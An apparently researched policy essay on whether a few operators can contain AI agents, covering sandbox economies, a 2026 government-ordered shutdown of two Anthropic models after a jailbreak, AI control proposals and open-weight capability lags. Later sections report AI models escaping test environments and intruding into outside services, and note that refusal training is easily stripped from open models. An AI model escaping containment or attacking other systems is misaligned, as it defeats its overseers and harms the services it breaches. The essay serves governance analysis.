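# Open-weight models, agent protocols and the limits of containing AI agents through a few operators

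## The claim that a few operators can contain AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as calling software tools, sending messages or buying things. Of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 were released or received a major update to their agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

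One company may run an AI agent's model, another may own the computers, and a third may sell the software through which the user gives instructions. An operator is a company that an agent depends on to run, and that can therefore monitor it, refuse to serve it or cut it off. Operator-based containment means keeping agents within set limits through rules that their operators enforce. This approach is attractive because a government that wanted to stop agents from opening bank accounts in invented names would have to persuade a handful of firms instead of millions of users. Two developments count against this approach. Some developers publish the weights of capable models (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Open protocols also now let agents use tools and hand over tasks across company lines.

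### Sandbox economies and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It describes the boundary between those markets and the human economy by its "permeability", meaning how far events on each side affect the other. Its warning example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually explained as a chain reaction among trading programs far simpler than today's agents. A crash among agents would spill into ordinary people's savings and wages if the sandbox were highly permeable, but would stay within the agents' own accounts if it were nearly sealed.

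A fully sealed sandbox would produce nothing of value to anyone outside it. A fully permeable one that arose by accident would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary economy, which is roughly where Tomašev and colleagues think things are heading. Their proposals fall between these extremes. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under some supervision. They might carry signed digital credentials that a regulator could revoke. Software might monitor the market at machine speed, temporarily freeze suspicious accounts and refer only the hardest cases to human reviewers.

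Tomašev and colleagues call the permeability of the boundary the "critical and controllable design variable", but add that no single actor controls it. Permeability results from human choices, so it could be different, but different people make those choices. A shop that lets agents check out raises it a little, a bank that gives an agent a card raises it a little more, and neither can undo what the other did. Lowering it is therefore a collective action problem, and the difficulty of coordinating makes the accidental, open outcome more likely. The case for a few operators is best read as an answer to this difficulty. Five firms can agree far more easily than everybody who might ever deal with an agent, provided the five are in a position to decide.

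### The financial perimeter

The financial perimeter separates the institutions and activities that need a licence and supervision from those that do not, and private firms enforce it on the state's behalf. A government cannot inspect every payment, so it controls who may take deposits and move money, and makes each licensed firm answer for its own customers. In the United States, a firm cannot accept federally insured deposits without a charter as a bank, credit union or thrift (a savings institution). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) looks to finance and aviation for models of how to regulate AI through private intermediaries. It notes that, under international standards against money laundering, financial institutions must keep records, verify identities and act to prevent illicit flows. A customer whom one bank turns away faces the same questions at the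 next, and doing without a bank is awkward for anyone who has to pay suppliers or staff.

Agent platforms are rather like banks. They have customers with accounts and payment details, the agents' traffic passes through their systems, and they can suspend a customer in seconds. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how governments and the public could learn what agents are doing, suggests that the company running an agent could pause a flagged action until it has confirmed the user's approval, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

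Unlike banks, agent platforms don't need a charter in most countries. A platform refuses customers under its own terms of service, and a rival may write laxer ones. Thousands of banks behave roughly alike because the law requires it. Where no such law binds agent platforms, containment has to rely on there being few of them instead of on licensing, as finance does.

### The parts of an agent

Whether a company could play the part of the bank depends on what it supplies. Tomašev and colleagues treat an agent as a language model plus a conventional program that keeps the model running and on task. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), a paper from the company Fewsats, adds that an agent needs an identity, a way to find services, interfaces it can use and a means of payment before it can do business. Grouped by supplier, these parts fall into five categories.

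| Part | What it contributes | Usual supplier | What the supplier can see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text from which each next action follows | The model's developer, through a paid service; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy | A developer that serves the model itself can see requests and answers, and can close the account |
| Agent program (also called a runtime or harness) | Holds the instructions, memory and tool access | An agent platform, or software the user installs | A platform can see the whole task, cap spending and require approval |
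| Host | Runs the computers on which the weights are loaded and answers computed | The model provider, a cloud company or the user | A cloud company knows its customer and the computing used, and can switch the machines off |
| Tools | Supply outside data and services | Software firms and websites | Each sees the requests it receives and can refuse them |
| Accounts | Give the agent logins, email addresses and payment cards | Banks, payment firms, shops | Each sees its own transactions and can freeze them |

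The suppliers of the first three parts are the operators, since the agent cannot run without them. A shop or website is usually a counterparty, someone the agent wants to deal with, and an agent that loses one can carry on with others.

One firm may play several roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent program of its ChatGPT Agent, so it can see the user's instruction, the steps in between and the purchase at the end. A company that rents out bare computers sees far less. Heim and colleagues judge that cloud companies can tell from billing and technical data how much computing a customer uses, and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. The companies cannot learn finer details without direct access to the customer's code and data. Contracts can further limit what a provider sees. By early 2024, according to *Visibility into AI Agents*, some business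 customers could already use language models without having their inputs or outputs logged.

Account requirements usually get too little attention as a way to contain agents. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino describe an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who must register a domain, open a cloud account, provide a credit card number and enter a code sent to his phone to turn a sales dashboard into a product. They see these steps as obstacles that keep agents out of markets, and they want new infrastructure to remove them. But the same steps could help contain agents, because a company can refuse at each one.

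### Four conditions

A few operators can hold the boundary only if four conditions hold at once.

1. Coverage: every agent that matters depends on some operator.
2. Fewness: those operators are few enough to coordinate.
3. Control: they can watch an agent, refuse it and withdraw what it needs.
4. No substitute: an agent that one operator refuses cannot get the same service from someone out of reach.

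In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber, and the agent's platform requires a person to approve any order above €5,000. The firm needs €18,000 of oak by Friday and the manager is away, so the agent places four orders of €4,500. If all four conditions hold, the platform's monitoring software quickly links the orders, and the platform suspends the agent and warns the other platforms. They apply the same rule and refuse the agent until a manager has signed.

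If the furniture maker instead runs an open-weight model and a free agent program on a workstation in its own office, no platform can stop the agent, and a spending limit exists only if someone at the firm has written one into the software. The timber merchant and the bank see four unremarkable payments.

If there are many operators instead of a few, the agent still runs on a platform, but that platform is one of perhaps four hundred. Some platforms add up split orders and others do not, and the companies have not agreed on a definition. A platform that suspends the agent does not know which others to warn.

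Control can fail even where operators are few. If the furniture maker's contract rules out logging, or its program sends two of the orders through one company's model and two through another's, each provider sees at most two ordinary purchases. *Visibility into AI Agents* covers the second possibility, in which a user combines systems from several providers and no single system is significant enough to justify monitoring.

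The last condition can fail even if the platform spots the split orders, suspends the agent and warns rival platforms. The furniture maker can copy the agent's instructions and supplier list to a service abroad that runs a comparable model and never joined the agreement, and still receive the oak on Friday.

A furniture maker in a hurry has some reason to look for a gap in the boundary, but the people the rule is meant to stop have the most. A boundary that covers 95% of agents might therefore cover a much smaller share of the harmful ones. The relevant measure is the share of harmful agents covered, and counting all agents or all agent traffic can make the boundary look safer than it is.

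### Who makes the claim

None of the works closest to this claim asserts all four conditions. Different groups hold different parts of it, mostly with caveats, so the strongest version has to combine their positions.

*Visibility into AI Agents* makes the nearest claim about how much agent activity a few operators could cover. It says that deployers, the companies that run agents or the models inside them as a service, likely account for a "substantial fraction" of agent activity, because the most capable models are available only through them and using a deployer may be easier than running a system oneself. The first reason dates from January 2024, and its strength depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance. Convenience may last longer, but it does little to keep someone who is trying to hide from using other means. The paper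 acknowledges that a malicious actor could build an agent from downloadable parts to avoid detection. Its fallbacks are cloud companies, which can notice large deployments, and tool and service providers, which can refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. An agent could get around the identifier check by clicking through a website as a person would.

Heim and colleagues come closest to claiming that the operators are few. They want cloud companies to keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks must know their customers, and they observe that the companies able to handle the most advanced AI are "much fewer in number than banks". But their scheme is for frontier AI and targets customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so it would not cover the furniture maker's agent.

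Staufer and colleagues offer evidence nearer to ordinary agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This concentration is partly a result of how they chose the agents. An agent had to work off the shelf for someone with no software engineering skill, which excluded the frameworks that developers use to build their own. It had to be a general-purpose public product, which excluded companies' internal agents and specialised ones. It also needed a large following or a prominent developer, for instance one worth at least a billion dollars. The index is therefore good evidence that popular products rely on three companies' models, but it provides almost no evidence about the agents people build for themselves.

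The case for control has become more specific. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful agent whose owner is unknown. Someone who encounters the agent feeds it a unique value, a "canary", and the company serving the model can then search its traffic for that value to find the responsible customer. The method can be used with any model that a vendor hosts, including open-source ones, so publishing a model's weights ends this kind of control only when users also host the model themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, instead proposes control through shared systems outside the agents that attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. Its description of those systems does not require that a few companies own them.

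The remaining condition is that there is no substitute, and here *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) argues for what ought to exist. It takes the sandbox idea much further than the group had in September. It proposes a market for agents that is separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and people would check consequential outputs before they took effect. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or halt the market. International agreements would ensure that misaligned agents had "no safe havens".

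They acknowledge three weaknesses. Agents are useful because they affect the real world, but every channel through which they do so is also a way to escape containment, which they call the leakage problem. Human checkers may not keep up with the volume. Enforcement also needs some central machinery, and anyone who captured it could disable the safeguards or use them against others. The proposal by Heim and colleagues also depends on governments, because unless many countries adopt it, AI work would move to wherever oversight is weakest.

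The strongest version of the claim is that most agent activity passes through a few model providers, that those providers can trace an agent and stop it, and that if enough governments cooperated, an agent the providers refused to serve would have no comparable alternative. Whether most activity passes through a few providers is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each new open-weight release. The last part depends on an agreement among governments that the proposals call for but that does not yet exist.

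### Closed platforms and an open web of agents

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), by economists at Microsoft Research, examines the same structure through a hypothetical economy in which each consumer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. It distinguishes between unscripted and unrestricted communication. Whether agents can communicate unscripted, meaning that any two can work out a deal in ordinary language, is a technical matter. Whether their communication is also unrestricted depends on who lets which agents talk to each other.

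If a few dominant firms restrict communication between agents, they could create "agentic walled gardens" like today's app stores. Meta took a step in that direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. The alternative is a "web of agents" that any agent can join, where assistants act like browsers and service agents like websites. Rothschild and colleagues argue that a walled garden can filter out fraudulent sellers, make good ones easier to find and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but also lets its owner take a large cut and shut out competitors. They say an open web favours competition and new products, but needs many companies and governments to agree on standards for discovery, trust and security.

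The choice they describe, between a walled garden and an open web, would largely determine whether a few operators can contain AI agents, though containment is not their subject. In a walled garden, commercial motives would leave a few operators in control, since a firm that screens out crooked sellers to protect its commission can also screen out an agent for any other reason. An open web would remove both the small number of operators and their control, for the same reasons that make it attractive to consumers.

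In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues recommended both open standards, to prevent walled gardens, and a containment infrastructure that could freeze a malfunctioning agent. These aims are in tension. One of the identity systems they consider for high-value agents is anchored to the Bitcoin blockchain, and they count its resistance to censorship as a merit, but an identity that nobody can suppress is of limited help to an operator that wants to shut an agent out. They try to reconcile the two aims through registration. Any registered agent could deal with any other, and the law might even forbid dealings with unregistered agents. That would let the market stay open while keeping the boundary, but it would move the job of refusing agents from a few operators to every shop, bank and website that an agent might approach.

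## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. Both are closed models, whose weights are held only by Anthropic and its authorised hosts, so users can reach them only through a service. The shutdown shows how quickly an operator can withdraw models that agents depend on.

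### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

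At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

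The shutdown also had to reach companies that resell Claude. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside Amazon's infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), an outage record, reproduces a notice that AWS posted about four hours after the letter arrived. According to the notice, Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke both models for all users in all regions.

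GitHub removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). At GitLab, another software-development platform, the agent chat returned errors until engineers removed the model. According to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), users had to pick another model by hand.

Every other Claude model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's strongest general model. Microsoft opened the Claude models on its Foundry service to all customers on 29 June, while the two newest were still unavailable, as Virtualization Review reported in *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

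Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Engineers at Classmethod, an AWS reseller, found it working on Bedrock that day too (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

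Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter stops a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic conceded that the filter would also flag harmless coding work more often.

### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a written notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issues these letters, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

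The order's treatment of access as an export was doubtful. US rules do count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the Bureau's own 2016 rule, potential access alone is not a release, and that the regulations had treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The regulation cited in the letter was also an odd choice, since it concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals.

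Commerce could have replied that access might let some of the technology out, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible that Commerce had the authority, because some of a model's answers could count as controlled technical information. But the order covered whole models rather than particular answers, and he doubted that remote use was an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law already did.

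A control on model weights would have had a much firmer legal basis. But a closed model's weights never leave the servers, and such a control would have reached Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. One customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The shutdown took effect long before any court could have tested the order, since a company facing criminal penalties has reason to comply even if it is unsure the order is lawful.

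### What the operator of a closed model holds

A company that keeps its model's weights private has five main powers over the people and agents that use the model. The June events tested some of these powers more than others.

| Power | What it allows | What June 2026 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Deciding who may sign up and what they must prove | Accounts could not separate users by nationality, but could separate approved organisations from others |
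| Logs | Keeping requests and answers, and searching them for misuse | The shutdown did not depend on them |
| Filters | Blocking certain requests and answers automatically | Amazon's researchers got past them, and Anthropic added a stronger one within weeks |
| Bans | Closing the account of a customer who breaks the rules | Not tested, since the order named models and not offenders |
| Withdrawal | Ceasing to serve a model at all | Worked within hours, including at resellers |

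The withdrawal worked because only Anthropic and a handful of cloud companies hosted the model, few enough to act together and cut off every user in an evening. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this power. Khawam (2026) starts from that loss in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and asks what export controls can still do.

Logs matter more for routine containment, but they covered less than the speed of the shutdown might suggest. Anthropic kept Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that this lost it goodwill with customers. The rule covered only Fable 5. According to GitHub, all other Claude models in Copilot ran under "zero data retention". Business administrators also had to switch Fable 5 on and thereby accept the logging, so a firm that did not want its use logged could leave the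 setting off and use Opus 4.8.

If the furniture maker from the previous section had been running its timber-buying agent on Fable 5, the shutdown would have stopped the agent until someone chose another Claude model. The agent could then have kept splitting orders to stay below the approval limit. Stopping that behaviour takes logs, filters and bans that cover spending, and the June events offer little evidence about them.

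### A coarse switch

Anthropic cut off its American customers as well to keep out foreign nationals, because its accounts held names and payment details but no proof of citizenship. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to collect that proof. Anthropic described the service as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Agents make sorting users even harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned companies that the controls could apply not only to people logging in but also to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model. A company's agent may send one request for an American manager and another for a Brazilian colleague, and the model provider sees the same company account both times.

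The partial return on 26 June was more precise. The government supplied a list of organisations, and the licence exemption also covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer needed to know anyone's nationality. An operator can therefore apply a rule selectively if the rule depends on something it already records, such as which organisation pays the bill. Rules for agent markets would often depend on facts that model providers don't record, such as whether an agent's owner has a licence to trade or whether two agents belong to the same person.

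### The government's purpose

The stated worry behind the order was that hostile actors would bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order did not cover what agents may buy or whom they may deal with.

Anthropic acted only when ordered to. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It complied within hours of the order. The episode is good evidence that a state can exert control through a few operators, but weaker evidence that operators would voluntarily enforce a limit against their commercial interest.

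The government's motives were also disputed. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with the matter called it a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

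Banks also need licences, but under standing rules that apply to all of them. In this case, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In a letter to him on 18 June, four members of Congress asked what criteria would restore access, who would decide, and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

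Anthropic, which had a stake in the matter, reported that Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the order removed one source of a capability that anyone could still get elsewhere. The comparison does not cover the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), nevertheless advised assuming that open-source models were less than a year behind.

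### Did customers move to open models?

Companies with something to sell quickly argued that customers should control their own models. Within days of the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and said that frontier intelligence should not be open to withdrawal "by a handful of rules" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The Japanese company Sakana promised freedom from export controls (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Better evidence for this view comes from The Information, where developers and executives told a reporter that they felt burned after building on models such as Fable 5.

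Traffic data can show whether anybody switched to other models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study, used daily token counts from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
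| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The study concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers, but its data support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic lost 3.1 points from its peak, but that peak was the week Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic ended June only 1.5 points below where it started the month. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks without a shutdown.

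On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown, GLM traffic was about 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The investor Tunguz observes that new models regularly draw a surge of testing on OpenRouter, so the launch explains the timing at least as well as the loss of Fable 5. It is unclear from the data whether developers switched deliberately or their software rerouted requests automatically.

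Chinese companies known for cheap open models were already ahead before Fable 5 came out. In the week of 2–8 June, DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax together had about two-thirds of the traffic reported in *Quantitative Analysis*. Price was an obvious reason. Gordon put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Coinbase's chief executive said his company was trying GLM 5.2 and a Kimi model, and gave flat AI spending as the benefit. In August, Gizmodo was still reporting that businesses found Fable 5 too expensive and its safeguards too strict.

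As far as OpenRouter's data show, few of Anthropic's paying customers left. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had about 12% of tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of all spending. OpenRouter leaves out what large firms buy directly from Anthropic and attracts developers who want to switch easily, so it probably overstates movement in the wider market. A developer who moved to GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter also still depended on another operator to run the model. The shutdown gave customers a new reason to want models they could run themselves, but these figures show little sign that many acted on it in June.

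### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A month later, an operator lost control of its own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, in what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, as the model that escaped.

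The opinion piece *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says that the models went unchecked on the internet for four days, used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, and targeted a customer of another AI company. Congressman Ted Lieu was promoting a bill on the subject, so he had reason to stress the danger. But *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also found deep flaws in the security practices of leading laboratories and in the rules that govern them.

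OpenAI was the developer, host and user, so it had no anonymous customer to identify or reseller to notify, and it could have ended the test at any time. The monitoring and the barrier around the test failed. Anthropic, by contrast, had known which models to switch off because a letter named them.

Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran responded with an "AI Kill Switch Act". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to comply, and they would also have to report incidents. The bill would give something like the June order a basis in law, but nobody can order a shutdown or report an incident until somebody notices that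 an agent has escaped.

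## What is lost when model weights are published: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in an evening because only it and a few cloud companies held the weights. Z.ai gave up that ability days later when it released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already done the same with V4-Pro. Either company can still close its paid service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights still has a working copy and can share it.

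### Which powers survive publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of an operator's powers pass to whoever hosts a copy. The host is often another company, because the strongest open models need more computing power than most users own. That company can control how its customers use the model, much as Anthropic can with its own customers, but it cannot control anyone else's copy.

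| Power | If a company hosts the copy | If the user runs the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The host chooses its customers, but those it turns away can try another host | Nobody has to sign up |
| Logs | The host can keep requests and answers | Only the user has them |
| Filters | The host can add them | The user decides whether to have any |
| Bans | The host can close an account | There is no account to close |
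| Withdrawal | The host can stop serving the model, but other copies keep working | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Refusal training | Comes with the weights, unless the host alters it | Comes with the weights, but the user can often undo it |

A user who rents bare computers falls between the two columns, because the cloud company can still switch the machines off.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stresses that the loss is permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) also lists a less obvious loss, the ability to repair safeguards as people find ways around them. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic put every request to Fable 5 through a new filter. Z.ai could publish a corrected GLM-5.2 after a similar discovery, but it could not make anyone install the new version, and the people exploiting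 the flaw would have the least reason to switch.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is different because its effects are in the weights. A downloaded model still refuses, but someone who wants to remove the refusals often can. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice did this to Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes, using tools built for the purpose, according to Curry's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (2026). The altered models responded to prompts about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal credit card data. This is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weak evidence that the answers would have worked. Neither model was near the frontier, and Google had already released Gemma 4.

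Some stronger models had few safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying the task a few times.

A developer can do more before it publishes the weights. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had cut back the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot AI had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Leaving dangerous material out of training should last longer than refusal training, because the model has less dangerous ability for someone to uncover. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called this approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". The developer also has to get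 it right before release, because it cannot recall published weights.

### How far behind the open models are

Losing these powers would matter much less if open models were years behind closed ones. To measure the gap in hacking ability, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with earlier closed models in two ways.

The first test used 70 "narrow" tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. AISI graded 18 as within reach of a technically minded beginner, 25 as suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

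The second was a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
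| Result on the range | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full range run | About $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not a frontier model for hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro was at least 7 months behind on the cyber range, and probably more.

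AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The ranges have no defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The costs are based on developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. AISI also warns against applying the results beyond hacking.

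Later evidence makes it less certain that the gap is closing. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking in October 2026, scored about as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it doesn't suggest further narrowing either.

The lag looks shorter for general ability. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI found open models about 7 months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

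### Kimi K3

AISI's July study did not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July with a promise to publish the weights by the 27th. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed that model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. Because an attacker can keep trying, one success in ten suggests more danger than the average of 17 steps does. But on a real network, nine noisy failures might alert someone, which the simulation does not account for.

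In the other test, ExploitBench, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The assessment was preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

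The two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do. A criminal who signs up for one of those models faces the safeguards, and the provider can close the account. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The difference between what a closed and an open model will do for a criminal is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

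Ding and Anderson reported that Kimi K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, although unlike some closed models it did not then attack other companies' websites. AISI was running the test and could deal with the escape. If the same thing happened on a private user's computer, only that user would be able to notice.

### What a lag does to a boundary

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an exact definition of capability lag. Take an open model's release date and subtract the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. On the general index used there, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models were where open models are now, and it cannot show how long open models will take to cover the remaining distance.

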